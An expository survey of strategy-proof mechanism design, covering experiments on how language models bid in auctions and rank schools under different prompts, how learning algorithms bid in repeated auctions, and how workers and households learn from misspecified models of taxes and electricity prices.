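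Börgers and Li (2018), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, loosen the requirements instead. They call a mechanism strategically simple if people can choose well using only their beliefs about the others, without considering what the others believe. Any mechanism with a dominant strategy qualifies, since its participants need no beliefs at all. The weaker standard is useful where no good mechanism has a dominant strategy, but it does not explain why people overbid in an auction that already meets it.

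### What simplicity costs in school matching

Obviously strategy-proof mechanisms cannot achieve some goals. Clearinghouses that place doctors in hospitals and children in schools often use deferred acceptance. Each student submits a ranking of schools, and a computer applies to the student's first choice. Each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest. The computer then sends rejected students to their next choices, where they can displace provisionally kept applicants, and continues until no school rejects anyone.

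The resulting match is stable, meaning that no student and school would both prefer each other to what they got. Honest ranking is a dominant strategy for students. A student rejected by their first choice competes for their second on the same terms as if they had ranked it first, so they gain nothing by ranking a safer school higher. Applicants still misreport in laboratories, surveys and real matches, even though the organisers advise them that honesty is in their interest.

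In *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof*, Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2015) proved that, in general, no procedure can produce the same match while making it obvious that honesty is safe. The difficulty arises when priorities form a cycle, for example, when one school ranks Ana above Ben and Ben above Cal, while another ranks Cal above Ana. Some cycles still allow an obvious procedure, but Ashlagi and Gonczarowski built a market of three students and three schools in which no stable mechanism is obviously strategy-proof. The same is true of any larger market that contains this pattern, and some such pattern is almost certain to appear in a large market with random priorities. *Classification of Priorities Such That Deferred Acceptance is Obviously Strategyproof* (2020) examines exactly which priorities allow an obvious version.

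Where priorities contain no cycle, an obvious procedure does exist, in which students answer questions instead of submitting a ranking. A student who has top priority at a remaining school is asked whether it is their favourite of those left. Saying yes secures the seat immediately. A student who truthfully says no, and keeps answering truthfully, will end up with something at least as good. Neither answer requires any thought about the other students. With cyclical priorities like those in Ashlagi and Gonczarowski's market, someone in any stable procedure must eventually face a question to which a lie might turn out better than the truth, as far as a person who can't compare the two answers case by case can tell.

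### The same tests on language models

Zhu and colleagues gave both tasks to four language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. The models read the rules in a prompt, wrote a short plan and then acted. They did not receive the repeated payoffs that train bidding algorithms. Zhu and colleagues chose these older models because they understand the task but still make enough mistakes for an improvement to be visible.

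In the auctions, three copies of a model competed, each with a value between $0 and $49. The table gives the average gap between bid and value.

| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

Every model bid closer to its true value in the clock auction, and the $10 and $20 errors seen in sealed bids largely disappeared. This clock did not show when rivals dropped out, so that information can't explain the improvement. Averages of this kind understate the error of a model whose overbids and underbids cancel out. Claude's typical sealed bid was about $2 above or below its value.

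On average the models underbid, whereas people overbid. This seems to be because the models' most common plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin, which only makes sense when winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o seems to have learned this as general advice and applied it to all three auction types. It stated this intention in 66% of its plans for first-price auctions, 68% for second-price auctions and 60% for third-price auctions, where the winner pays the third-highest bid and theory recommends bidding more than one's value.

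The matching task had four students and four schools. Each prompt listed the student's true preferences in order, so an honest model only had to copy them out. It also included which schools most applicants seemed to favour, a fact that should make no difference. Claude still put 6% of school pairs in the wrong order, Gemini 8%, GPT-4o 1% and Gemma 3%.

Zhu and colleagues arranged the priorities without cycles so that they could also test the version with questions, apparently for the first time with either people or models. Comparing the rankings implied by the answers with the true ones gives an error rate of zero, but a student who says yes to the first question reveals no ranking, and the comparison misses some false answers. When they scored each decision instead, they found 16 errors in Claude's 194 decisions (8.2%), 3 in Gemma's 210, and none in the other two models'. These rates aren't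 comparable with the share of misordered pairs, so the experiment doesn't show that the questions made the students more honest.

In thirteen of its errors, Claude turned down its favourite school. The prompt may have contributed to these errors. It stated that a school a student declined would remain available, but another student could take it before the first student's next turn. If the prompt had been correct, Claude would have lost nothing by declining its favourite.

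### Sentences that helped and sentences that hurt

Changing the whole procedure is often impractical, so Zhu and colleagues also kept the sealed bids and full rankings and added text to the prompts. One such text, a payoff tree, listed what happens after each possible result. In the auction version, a bid above the others wins and pays the second-highest bid, while a lower bid loses and pays nothing. The tree ended with a note that the bid decides only which of these happens, not the price. Another text, a safety statement, was shorter and gave only the reason honesty is safe. In auctions, the reason was that a bid determines whether one wins but not what one pays, and in matching, that a rejection redirects an applicant without eliminating anyone.

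Other prompts encouraged the models to think harder. Some asked them to consider what the other participants would do, or what the others expected of them. Two more asked the students to imagine being rejected by their first choice, or by their first two, before ranking the schools. Another told the models to be averse to risk. The table shows averages across the four models.

| Added text | Bid minus value | Misordered pairs of schools |
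|---|---|---|
| None | −$2.67 | 4.2% |
| Payoff tree | −$1.13 | 1.7% |
| Safety statement | −$1.53 | 0.2% |
| What will the others do? | −$3.04 | 5.1% |
| What do they expect of you? | −$3.47 | 9.1% |
| Imagine one rejection | not tested | 7.8% |
| Imagine two rejections | not tested | 5.1% |
| Be averse to risk | −$4.71 | 18.8% |

The safety statement nearly eliminated the ranking errors. The evidence from the auctions is weaker. Both helpful texts reduced the average size of the bidding errors in all four model families, and each effect was statistically significant when tested alone. Neither effect remained significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for the twenty texts they had tried, or in a stricter test that treated each model family as a single observation. That test has little power with only four families.

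The harmful prompts asked for reasoning that a dominant strategy makes unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues suggest that imagining a rejection leads a model to play strategically if it fails to identify honesty as safe. A prompt to imagine one rejection raised Gemma's error rate from 2.6% to 12.7% but left Claude and Gemini largely unaffected. Gemini was also mostly unaffected by prompts to think about others. One prompt that mentioned rivals reduced the average error from $3.16 to $2.13. It told bidders that everyone was rational and knew everyone else to be rational, and asked whether all rational bidders would settle on one strategy. This strongly hinted that there was a single right answer, whereas the other prompts invited guesses about the competition.

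### Better bids without better explanations

If the helpful texts worked by making the models understand the auction, one would expect to see that understanding in their plans. Zhu and colleagues searched thousands of plans for phrases that would indicate it. The safety statement cut the average size of the bidding error from $3.20 to $1.95, but none of the 600 plans the models wrote after reading it repeated its point, and correct descriptions of the payment rule became no more common. The payoff tree reduced the error to $1.29, while the share of plans that mentioned the second-price rule stayed at 33%.

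A prompt that told models to consider the worst case for each bid raised the share of plans discussing worst cases from 2% to 43%. But the average error only fell from $3.24 to $3.07, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The plans were meaningful, since a model that named a dollar amount in its plan almost always bid close to it. A keyword search can miss an idea that a model put differently, but a language model that judged a sample of the plans by a broader standard found an explanation of why honesty is safe in 2.7% of them. A typical plan is 68 words long and leaves out most of what produced the bid, so the helpful texts may have changed how the models understood the auction in ways they did not write down. The results do rule out judging such a text by how good the explanations sound.

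The models may instead have treated the statement as advice, a possibility also raised by the experiments that hid the payoffs of a scoring rule. Telling a model that its bid is a maximum price and doesn't affect the payment is close to telling it how to bid, and the model could follow that without connecting it to the rules. A false safety statement would help separate the two explanations, because a model that reasons from the rules should reject it. Zhu and colleagues have tried false statements on stronger models but have not yet published the results.

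The clock auction is less open to this doubt, since its prompt gave the bidders no recommendation. There too, stating the right rule made little difference. Claude's exit prices differed from its value by $0.27 on average when its plan said to stay until the price reached that value, and by $0.43 when it didn't. Each step of computation reduced the payoff of Halpern and Pass's bettor, but a bidder in a clock auction needs hardly any computation, because at each price it only has to compare the price with its value.

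### Stronger models

Models that reason at length before answering mostly don't need this help. Zhu and colleagues ran the sealed auction with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and found an average error of 3 cents, so there was nothing left for the payoff tree or the safety statement to improve. Many of these models' plans contained a short proof that honest bidding is a dominant strategy. Such a proof was the main content of 55% of GPT-5's plans, compared with at most about 1% of the plans from any of the older models.

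Shah and colleagues found much the same for GPT-5-mini, whose average error in second-price auctions with independent values was 0.2% of the average honest bid, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o. When asked at each price in a clock auction whether to stay or leave, GPT-5-mini stated the dominant strategy and never completed the procedure, so they had no clock bids to compare. An interface that helps weaker bidders can evidently hinder a bidder that already knows the best strategy.

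Models that could reason did not always bid honestly, though. In one of their rewordings, Zhu and colleagues told bidders that they faced a "price to win", equal to the highest bid from anyone else, and would pay that price if they bid more. This is exactly the second-price rule, worded to make it easier to see that honest bidding is safe. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini continued to bid honestly. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from exact honesty to an average error of $8.70. In 145 plans, mostly written under this wording, Claude Sonnet 5 mistook the auction for a first-price one and correctly derived the best bid for that auction, which with three bidders is two thirds of one's value. GPT-4o's habit of bidding slightly below its value was a cruder form of the same mistake and usually cost it less.

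### When lying is hard to compute

Limits on reasoning can also help keep bidders honest. In the extension of Vickrey's auction to many items, the auctioneer finds the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges each bidder for the loss their presence causes the others. With many items, finding that allocation may take too much computing. Hartline and Lucier (2018), in *Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, explain that applying the same payment rule to an approximate solution removes the guarantee that honesty is a bidder's best strategy, because a bidder may profit from a lie that leads the approximation to a better allocation. Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen proposed feasible truthfulness, under which honesty only has to beat the lies a bidder is able to find. In one of their designs, a bidder who knows a useful lie reports honestly and submits the lie as a suggestion, which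 the auctioneer adopts only if it raises the total value.

When three or more candidates can win, every deterministic voting rule except dictatorship sometimes rewards a dishonest ballot. Some rules, including the single transferable vote, have a similar defence because finding that ballot is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. No known method solves all such problems quickly, though nobody has proved that none exists.

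NP-hardness gives elections only limited protection against manipulation, because it describes the worst cases as the number of candidates grows, and typical elections may be easy to manipulate. With three candidates and a reliable poll, a voter can try all six rankings. Hardness also doesn't deter people from lies that don't benefit them. Kagel and Levin's bidders had no profitable lie available, yet two thirds of their bids were too high.

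## Learning algorithms that bid in a truthful auction

Advertisers rarely enter each bid for space on a web page themselves. They tell a bidding program what an ad is worth to them, and the program bids in a long series of auctions. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) showed that with a standard kind of learning program, the second-price auction stops producing truthful bids, and users can then gain by lying to their own software. This happens even though the programs avoid the difficulty that people had in Li's experiments, which was recognizing that honest bidding is safe. Payoffs adjust a program directly, whether or not it represents that fact.

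### Regret, and an algorithm that keeps it low

A learner's regret is the difference between what the best single bid would have earned over all past rounds and what its actual bids earned. If b_t is its bid in round t, r_t is the rival's bid and u is the payoff, its regret after T rounds is

R_T = max over b of Σ u(b, r_t) − Σ u(b_t, r_t)

A no-regret learner's average regret, R_T / T, falls towards zero as rounds accumulate, whatever the rival does. This standard concerns only payoffs, so a learner can meet it without bidding truthfully. If an item is worth 50 cents to a bidder and the rival always bids more than that, every bid up to 50 cents earns nothing, so the bidder has no regret whichever of those bids it makes.

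Multiplicative weights is a widely used no-regret algorithm. It gives every possible bid b a weight w_b, which starts at 1, and chooses each bid with a probability proportional to its weight. After each auction, it works out the payoff u_b that each bid would have earned and updates all the weights:

w_b ← w_b × e^(η·u_b)

The learning rate η is a small number that sets how fast the bidder adjusts. Suppose η is 0.1, and a bidder with a value of $1 faces a rival bid of 50 cents in a second-price auction. Any bid above 50 cents would have earned 50 cents, so the weights on those bids grow by a factor of e^0.05, about 5%. The weights on lower bids stay the same. After 100 such rounds, each bid above 50 cents is about 150 times as likely as each bid below 50 cents.

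### How the loser stops learning

Kolumbus and Nisan's theorem on second-price auctions covers two bidders with different fixed values, such as $1 and 50 cents, whose bidding programs both use multiplicative weights. Bids come in steps of, say, one cent, and neither program bids above the value its user reported.

At first both programs bid at random. Sometimes the $1 program bids low. If it bids 20 cents, for example, any higher bid would have earned the 50-cent program 30 cents. Rounds like this shift the 50-cent program towards higher bids, and its truthful bid of 50 cents gains at least as much weight as any other.

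But these rounds soon stop occurring. The 50-cent program can choose among 51 bids, so it starts with a one in 51 chance of bidding truthfully, and that chance never falls. The $1 program therefore keeps facing bids of 50 cents, each of which shifts the $1 program's weight towards bids above 50 cents. Its chance of bidding lower shrinks geometrically, so its expected number of low bids stays limited however many rounds are played. Once the low bids stop, the 50-cent program loses whatever it bids. All its bids earn zero, so each weight is multiplied by e^0, or 1, and stays where the early rounds left it.

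Every bid from zero to 50 cents thus keeps a positive probability forever, and the winner pays less on average than the 50 cents it would have paid under truthful bidding. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation, the average price was about 27 cents. A loser bidding completely at random would have produced a price of 25 cents, so the loser learned very little from the early rounds. The winner doesn't become truthful either. Its bids end up spread evenly between 50 cents and $1, because every bid in that range wins at the same price.

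The limit here is in the learner's search. Truthful bidding is dominant, but a program that learns from differences in payoff needs truth to earn more than other bids, not just as much, in order to learn it. Under the binarized scoring rule, small lies reduce the payoff very little. A program that always loses a second-price auction gets the same payoff whether it bids truthfully or too low.

### Lying to one's own software

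If one user values the item at 40 cents and the other at 50 cents, and both report honestly, the first user's program loses almost every auction and earns nothing. If the first user instead reports a value of $1, the programs behave as in the previous example, and that user wins almost every time, pays about 27 cents and gains about 13 cents per auction. Larger exaggerations gain even more, because a program with a very high reported value almost never bids below 50 cents, even early on, so its rival gets fewer chances to learn to bid higher.

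Exaggeration isn't a dominant strategy, however. If the other user had also exaggerated, to 90 cents, the first user would pay an average of about 45 cents for something worth 40. Kolumbus and Nisan found many possible equilibria between the users and no natural way to predict which one would occur.

Users can sometimes gain by giving their own software the wrong goal. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, explain that a no-regret program responds well to what its rivals do but takes no account of how its own behaviour changes theirs. In their example, two firms use programs to decide how much to produce. Each unit costs a firm 1/2, and the market price is 1 minus total output. With honest reports, each firm produces 1/6 and earns 1/36. If one firm tells its program that its cost is only 3/8, the program produces 1/4. That would be too much if the rival's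 output were fixed, but the rival's program cuts its output to 1/8, and the lying firm's profit rises to 1/32. The other firm has the same incentive to lie, and in the equilibrium between users both report a cost of 2/5 and earn only 1/50 each.

### Truthful reports in a first-price auction

People bidding for themselves in a first-price auction should bid below their value. Kolumbus and Nisan find that when learning programs bid for them, people should report their values honestly and let the programs lower the bids.

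In a first-price auction, the winner's payoff depends on its own bid, so the $1 program learns to bid only slightly more than its rival. If it settles at 30 cents, bids from 31 to 49 cents would have won at a profit for the 50-cent program, which shifts towards them. The $1 program then has to raise its own bid to keep winning. Bids stop rising only when the price is close to 50 cents, the second-highest value. A user who wins therefore pays about what the rival reported, just as in a second-price auction with honest bidders. The user with a value of 40 cents could still win by reporting $1, but would pay about 50 cents and lose about 10 cents each time.

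This theorem also assumes two bidders, fixed values, bids in small steps and no bidding above the reported value. It covers no-regret learners that are mean-based, such as multiplicative weights. A mean-based learner almost never chooses a bid whose total payoff so far is well below another's. The theorem further assumes that the long-run pattern of bids settles down, which Kolumbus and Nisan observed in simulations but did not prove. Under these conditions, honest reporting is a dominant strategy for users, apart from a loss that vanishes in the long run.

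Low regret alone would not be enough. Suppose both users have a value of $1, and their programs always bid the same amount as each other, rotating evenly through 0, 46, 64 and 73 cents. Each program earns about 27 cents per auction, and no fixed bid would have earned it more, so neither has any regret. The auctioneer receives 46 cents on average instead of nearly $1. The mean-based condition rules out this pattern as a long-run outcome.

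More recent work on some other learners does not assume that bids settle down. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin, 2026) studies programs that repeatedly adjust their bid probabilities in the direction that raises their expected payoff. If the two bidders with the highest values use this method, average revenue ends up no more than two bid steps below the second-highest value. The other bidders may do anything except bid above their values.

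Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions*, reach a similar result for programs that meet a stricter standard, under which a program could not have gained by replacing every use of one bid with another. With k bid steps, their bound on the number of auctions needed to get within a further ε of the target is proportional to k⁵/ε². For 100 steps and an ε of 0.01, that is about 10¹⁴ auctions, ignoring constants, although their experiments converged faster.

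Honest reporting is not always the best policy in auctions where winners pay their own bids. Kolumbus and Nisan also studied the sale of two ad slots, one of which gets half as many clicks as the other, to two users who each value a click at $1. In equilibrium, one user exaggerates as much as possible and the other reports about 54 cents. The auctioneer gets 11% of the total value, compared with 31% if both users had been honest, and the users keep the rest. These figures come from a formula that fits the simulations but that Kolumbus and Nisan could not derive theoretically. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) extends the single-item result to auctions with a minimum price, with the caveat that the winning bid may not settle if the higher-value bidder doesn't care about the price.

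### Making honesty pay for the loser

Kolumbus and Nisan implicitly assumed that both programs learn at the same speed. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on their relative speeds. A winner with learning rate η_W takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/η_W to learn to outbid its rival. During that time, the loser's truthful bid gains on its other bids by a factor of about e^(c·η_L/η_W), where η_L is the loser's learning rate and c is a constant. If the two rates are similar, this factor is limited, and the loser keeps bidding too low. If η_L/η_W grows without limit as the number of auctions increases, so does the factor, and the loser becomes truthful.

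The same pattern holds in a broad class of truthful auctions without randomness. But an auctioneer can't rely on the right difference in speed, because nobody knows in advance which program will lose.

A better remedy is to make truth strictly more profitable than any other bid, even for a bidder with the lower value. Aggarwal and colleagues do this with what they call a staircase auction, for values between $0 and $1. A coin toss selects one of the two bidders, who then gets the item with a probability equal to the bid, so that a bid of 50 cents gives a 50% chance. One way to run it is to draw a price at random between $0 and $1 and sell at that price if the selected bidder has bid at least that much. A bidder with value v who bids b then has an expected payoff of

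v·b/2 − b²/4 = v²/4 − (v − b)²/4

Underbidding now reduces a bidder's expected earnings by a quarter of the squared difference between the bid and the value, measured in dollars. This formula has the same form as the Brier score. A bidder with a value of 50 cents expects to earn 6.25 cents by bidding truthfully and 4 cents by bidding 20 cents, regardless of what the rival does.

The staircase auction often gives the item to the wrong bidder or to nobody, so the auctioneer would not want to use it every time. But randomly replacing a second-price auction with it, even with a small probability, makes truthful bidding strictly best. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that mean-based no-regret programs then converge to truthful bidding as the number of auctions grows, whatever their learning rates. The most that users can gain by misreporting their values shrinks toward zero. The proof assumes fixed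 values, no overbidding and programs that learn what every possible bid would have earned.

If the auctioneer uses one fixed mixture for all T auctions, the total loss compared with truthful second-price bidding grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the auctioneer instead runs the staircase auction for an initial period and then switches to ordinary second-price auctions at a time fixed in advance, the loss grows roughly as √T. For a million auctions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, these losses are about 32,000 and 1,000 times the maximum value of an item. The switch works because a program that has learned to bid truthfully has no incentive to change its bids once it starts losing every auction.

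Extra randomness isn't always necessary. Aggarwal and colleagues cite earlier work by Feng and others in which programs learned to bid truthfully when the users' values changed from round to round, so that each program sometimes had the higher value. Kolumbus and Nisan mention that a long initial phase of random bidding has the same effect.

### Side payments and changing rules

These results assume that the programs' only payoffs come from the auction. Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, let users instruct their programs to pay each other. Suppose the user with a value of $1 has their program pay the 50-cent program one cent each time it bids zero. The user also commits their own program to paying a very large penalty if it ever bids anything but $1, which prevents the other user from profitably bribing it to lose. The 50-cent program earns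 one cent by bidding zero and nothing from any other losing bid, so it learns to bid zero. The $1 user then pays the auctioneer nothing and keeps 99 cents per auction.

This works against any no-regret programs and any number of bidders, as long as the two highest values differ. The losing program has a strict incentive to bid zero and learns to do so, so this does not depend on a weak signal as the earlier failure did. The guarantee for randomized auctions does not cover such payments.

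Side payments also undermine the first-price auction when the programs are mean-based. With the same two values, the $1 user's best simple offer is to pay the other user 25 cents whenever that user's program bids zero. By the formulas of Kolumbus and colleagues, this raises the $1 user's average gain from about 50 to 56 cents and the other user's from zero to 25 cents. The auctioneer's revenue falls from about 50 cents to 10 cents.

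The auctioneer can exploit learning programs too. Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, recounts earlier proofs that an auctioneer who keeps changing the rules can take the entire gain of a bidder using multiplicative weights. Zhao changes how the program represents its strategy when its value varies between rounds. The program stores the share of rounds in which it makes each bid, reserving higher bids for higher values, and updates these shares according to how each affects its payoff. If every bidder does this with a no-regret algorithm, including multiplicative weights, the auctioneer's average revenue is at most what the best truthful auction would bring in, plus an amount that vanishes over time. This holds even if the auction rules change every round, provided that a higher bid never reduces the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs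 nothing.

### Q-learning bidders

Programs that learn only from the bids they make can behave very differently. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(b) of the present and future reward from each bid. It usually chooses the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. After a bid earns a reward r, it updates the estimate for that bid alone:

Q(b) ← (1 − α)·Q(b) + α·(r + γ·max Q)

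Here α is the learning rate and γ is the weight on future rewards. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two such programs, each with a value of $1 for the item, choose among bids from 5 to 95 cents. Across 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each, the average price was 95 cents in second-price auctions and 24 cents in first-price auctions.

That looks like the reverse of Kolumbus and Nisan's finding. In the second-price auction, the main reason is that the users' values were equal. When both programs bid the same amount, each wins half the time and can immediately gain by bidding more, so neither gets stuck losing permanently.

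In the first-price auction, the difference comes from what the programs learn after each round. Suppose both bid 30 cents, so that each earns an average of 35 cents. One tries 40 cents and earns 60 cents by winning every round, until the other follows. Now they earn 30 cents each, less than before. Neither has updated its estimate for the 30-cent bid since abandoning it, so that bid still looks good and both drift back to it. When Banchio and Skrzypacz let the programs see the winning bid and update every estimate, the programs learned that bidding 30 cents earns nothing against a rival bidding 40, and prices rose close to 95 cents. Google began giving bidders this kind of information when it moved its display-ad auctions to the first-price format in 2019.

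Banchio and Skrzypacz also tried auctions in which the winner's payment depended mostly on the losing bid and slightly on its own. These auctions have no dominant strategy, but the programs still reached the highest bid, so dominance did not explain the high second-price bids. A more important factor was that the winner of a first-price auction gains by lowering its bid to just above its rival's, which helps the two programs coordinate on low bids again.

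Later studies disagree about how general the first-price problem is. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) finds that bids rise when a Q-learning program faces a different algorithm, or a Q-learner with different settings. The March 2026 revision of Rawat's *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) goes further, finding that the auction format had no significant overall effect on revenue across 1,024 Q-learning simulations that varied ten features of the programs and the market. Going from two bidders to four raised revenue by 21%.

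| Programs | Users' values | Second-price revenue | First-price revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights (Kolumbus and Nisan) | $1 and 50 cents | 27 cents | about 50 cents |
| Q-learning, two bidders (Banchio and Skrzypacz) | $1 each | 95 cents | 24 cents |
| Q-learning, varied settings (Rawat) | $1 each | 81 cents | 82 cents |

Revenue in Rawat's individual simulations varied widely around the average, from about 30 cents to $1. The results also differ for other kinds of software. Second-price auctions brought in more than first-price auctions when the programs estimated each bid's payoff from private signals about the item's value, but less when the programs scaled their bids to spread a fixed budget over many auctions. According to Rawat, the main bidding systems on large advertising platforms scale their bids in this way.

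## Workers who learn the wrong tax schedule

The Q-learning bidders kept an estimate of what each bid would earn but had no theory of how the auction set its price. People who respond to an incentive usually have a theory of how it works, which they use to interpret their earnings. If the theory has the wrong form, they can learn from years of results and still settle on behaviour that earns them less than they could have earned. Economists often illustrate this with a worker who faces a progressive tax, under which the rate rises with income, but can only conceive of a flat rate.

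### A worker who believes in a flat rate

Suppose a worker chooses an income z, measured in units of $100,000. The tax is z²/2, and the effort costs the worker the equivalent of another z²/2. The worker's payoff is

z − z²/2 − z²/2 = z − z²

This is highest at z = 1/2. A worker who understands the tax therefore earns $50,000, pays $12,500 in tax and is left with the equivalent of $25,000 after subtracting the cost of effort.

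The average tax rate is the tax divided by income, or z/2. The marginal rate, the share the tax takes of the next dollar, is z, twice as high. At $50,000 the two rates are 25% and 50%. The marginal rate determines whether a little more work is worthwhile, but someone who believes in a flat rate r thinks the two rates are the same. This worker expects a payoff of z − rz − z²/2 and so chooses an income of 1 − r.

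The worker estimates r from past tax bills. Suppose the worker happens to start at the best income, $50,000. The bill comes to 25% of income, which makes extra work look attractive, so the worker earns $75,000 the next year. That year's bill comes to 37.5%, and the worker cuts back to $62,500. The swings get smaller each year, and income settles where the choice and the estimate agree:

z = 1 − z/2, so z = 2/3

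The worker now earns about $66,700 and pays a third of it in tax. The payoff is 2/9, or about $22,200, which is $2,800 less than the worker could have had.

Later bills won't correct the mistake, because the worker expects to pay a third of $66,700 and does. A thousand more bills at the same income would only increase the worker's confidence that the tax is a flat 33%.

### The closest fit among wrong beliefs

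Esponda and Pouzo (2016) define such a resting point in general terms in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*. Each person has a subjective model, the set of beliefs they are able to hold about how actions lead to consequences. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each person acts optimally given their beliefs, and those beliefs fit the data that people's actions produce as closely as the person's model allows. Unlike an ordinary equilibrium, it does not require beliefs to be correct.

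The definition measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If Q(y | x) is the true probability of consequence y after action x, and Q_θ(y | x) is the probability according to belief θ, the divergence is

K(θ) = average of ln[Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x)]

The average weights each action by how often the person takes it and uses the true probabilities of its consequences. The divergence measures how much less likely the actual data are under a belief than under the truth. It also equals how much worse a forecaster with belief θ would do, on average, under the logarithmic score than one who knows the true probabilities. Actions the person never takes do not count, so a belief can fit the data perfectly and still be badly wrong about those actions.

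This measure follows from how a Bayesian learns. In *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a survey by Esponda and Pouzo (2026), an observer watches tosses of a fair coin but believes that the chance of heads must be 25%, 30%, 60% or 90%. If 50 of the first 100 tosses are heads, this result is about 800 times as likely under a 60% chance as under a 30% chance, and the ratio grows exponentially with more tosses. The observer ends up certain that the chance is 60%. If the observer considers only 25% and 75%, which are equally far from the truth, the belief keeps swinging between near-certainty in one and in the other. More data can therefore make a learner with an expressive limit more certain of something false.

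Behaviour may not settle either, but Esponda and Pouzo prove that if it does, it settles at a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

### It matters which wrong model the worker holds

In the paper's own tax examples, income also depends on luck, so the tax bills cover a range of incomes and contain evidence that the rate rises with income. One worker believes the rate is flat but varies randomly from year to year, and so attributes the higher rate in a good year to chance. This worker's best estimate is still the average rate, so under the tax z²/2 the worker still aims for about $66,700. More varied data does not help, because the worker considers only flat rates.

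Another worker also thinks the marginal rate is constant but allows for a fixed charge or credit on top of it. This worker fits a straight line to the tax bills. If luck follows a normal distribution, the slope of the best-fitting line equals the average marginal rate, which under the tax z²/2 is z. The worker therefore chooses 1 − z, and income settles at the correct $50,000. The worker comes to believe that the government takes 50% of every dollar and gives back a credit of about $12,500. The worker is wrong about the schedule as a whole but right about the reward for a little more work. A limit on what a learner can represent need not do harm if the learner can still represent the part of the payoff rule that determines its best choice.

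People with wrong models can also misread the effects of their own actions. Esponda and Pouzo describe an instructor who watches a student perform and then praises or criticizes. The student's performances vary purely by chance, so a better one usually follows a bad one, whatever the instructor says. An instructor who doesn't allow for this will conclude that criticism improves performance and praise worsens it. Undeserved praise or criticism hurts the instructor's reputation, but in equilibrium the instructor still criticizes some above-average performances. As that harm shrinks to zero, the instructor stops praising altogether.

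### Electricity bills and tax forecasts

In *Do Consumers Respond to Marginal or Average Price?*, Ito (2014) found field evidence of this mistake in household electricity use. Two power companies in Orange County, California, charged more per unit as a household's monthly use passed certain thresholds. The border between their territories ran through six cities, and households could not choose their supplier. Ito followed 40,729 households that stayed at the same address from 1999 to 2007. Because the companies changed their prices at different times, Ito could compare similar households on opposite sides of the border.

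If households responded to the marginal price, many would keep their use close to the thresholds. Ito found no such clustering, even at a threshold where the price of the next unit rose by more than 80%. The comparison across the border suggests that households did respond to prices. In 2002, 2003 and 2007, heavier users on the San Diego company's side saw their marginal price fall relative to their neighbours' while their average price rose. They reduced their use relative to those neighbours, which fits a response to the average price.

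Across the whole sample, a 10% rise in the previous month's average price reduced electricity use by about 0.8%. Once Ito accounted for average price, he found no detectable effect from either the actual marginal price or the marginal price households could have expected if they were unsure how much electricity they would use.

Ito calculates that the 2007 tiers raised total energy use by 0.27% compared with a flat price that would have earned the company the same profit, though policymakers often defend tiered prices as a way to save energy. The tiers would have reduced use by 2.33% if households had responded to the marginal price as strongly as they do to the average price.

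The electricity data show which price predicts behaviour but not what households believed. Some may have known about the tiers without working out which one they were in, especially since they could calculate an average price from just the bill's total and the amount used. Rees-Jones and Taubinsky (2020), in *Measuring “Schmeduling”*, measured beliefs more directly by giving people an incentive to forecast US federal income tax accurately. They estimate that 43% of people treat their own average rate as a flat rate for everyone. They found no sign that people do the same with their marginal rate. A simple mixture of these flat-rate forecasters and people who forecast correctly accounts for how far the population underestimates marginal tax rates. They also found the same habit in a controlled experiment with real stakes and varied tax schedules.

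*Misunderstanding nonlinear prices*, however, finds that some electricity customers in British Columbia make the opposite error and mistake the marginal price for the average price. They think crossing a threshold makes every unit more expensive, so they have too strong a reason to stay below it. A designer who corrects for one misperception could make matters worse for people with the other.

### Why better theories can lose

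A Bayesian who gives a progressive tax no chance will never believe in one, whatever tax bills they see. Wrong models can therefore disappear only if some people adopt new ones. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, study when wrong models disappear. In their model, each generation inherits a set of possible beliefs, picks the one that best fits the previous generation's results, and acts on it. Sets that lead to higher payoffs become more common. A few people then start to consider a wider set.

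A wider set of models always fits the data at least as well, but it doesn't always lead to better choices. In one example, workers choose an effort of 3, 4 or 5 and earn that amount on average. The tax takes a sixth of income up to about 5.3 and eleven twelfths of anything above that. The best effort is 4, but workers who believe in a flat rate choose 5. Some newcomers allow for a smoothly rising rate. They study the tax bills of people who earn about 5, close to where the rate jumps, and wrongly infer that tax rises steeply across the whole schedule. They choose an effort of 3 and do worse than the flat-rate workers, so their theory dies out even though it fits the data better.

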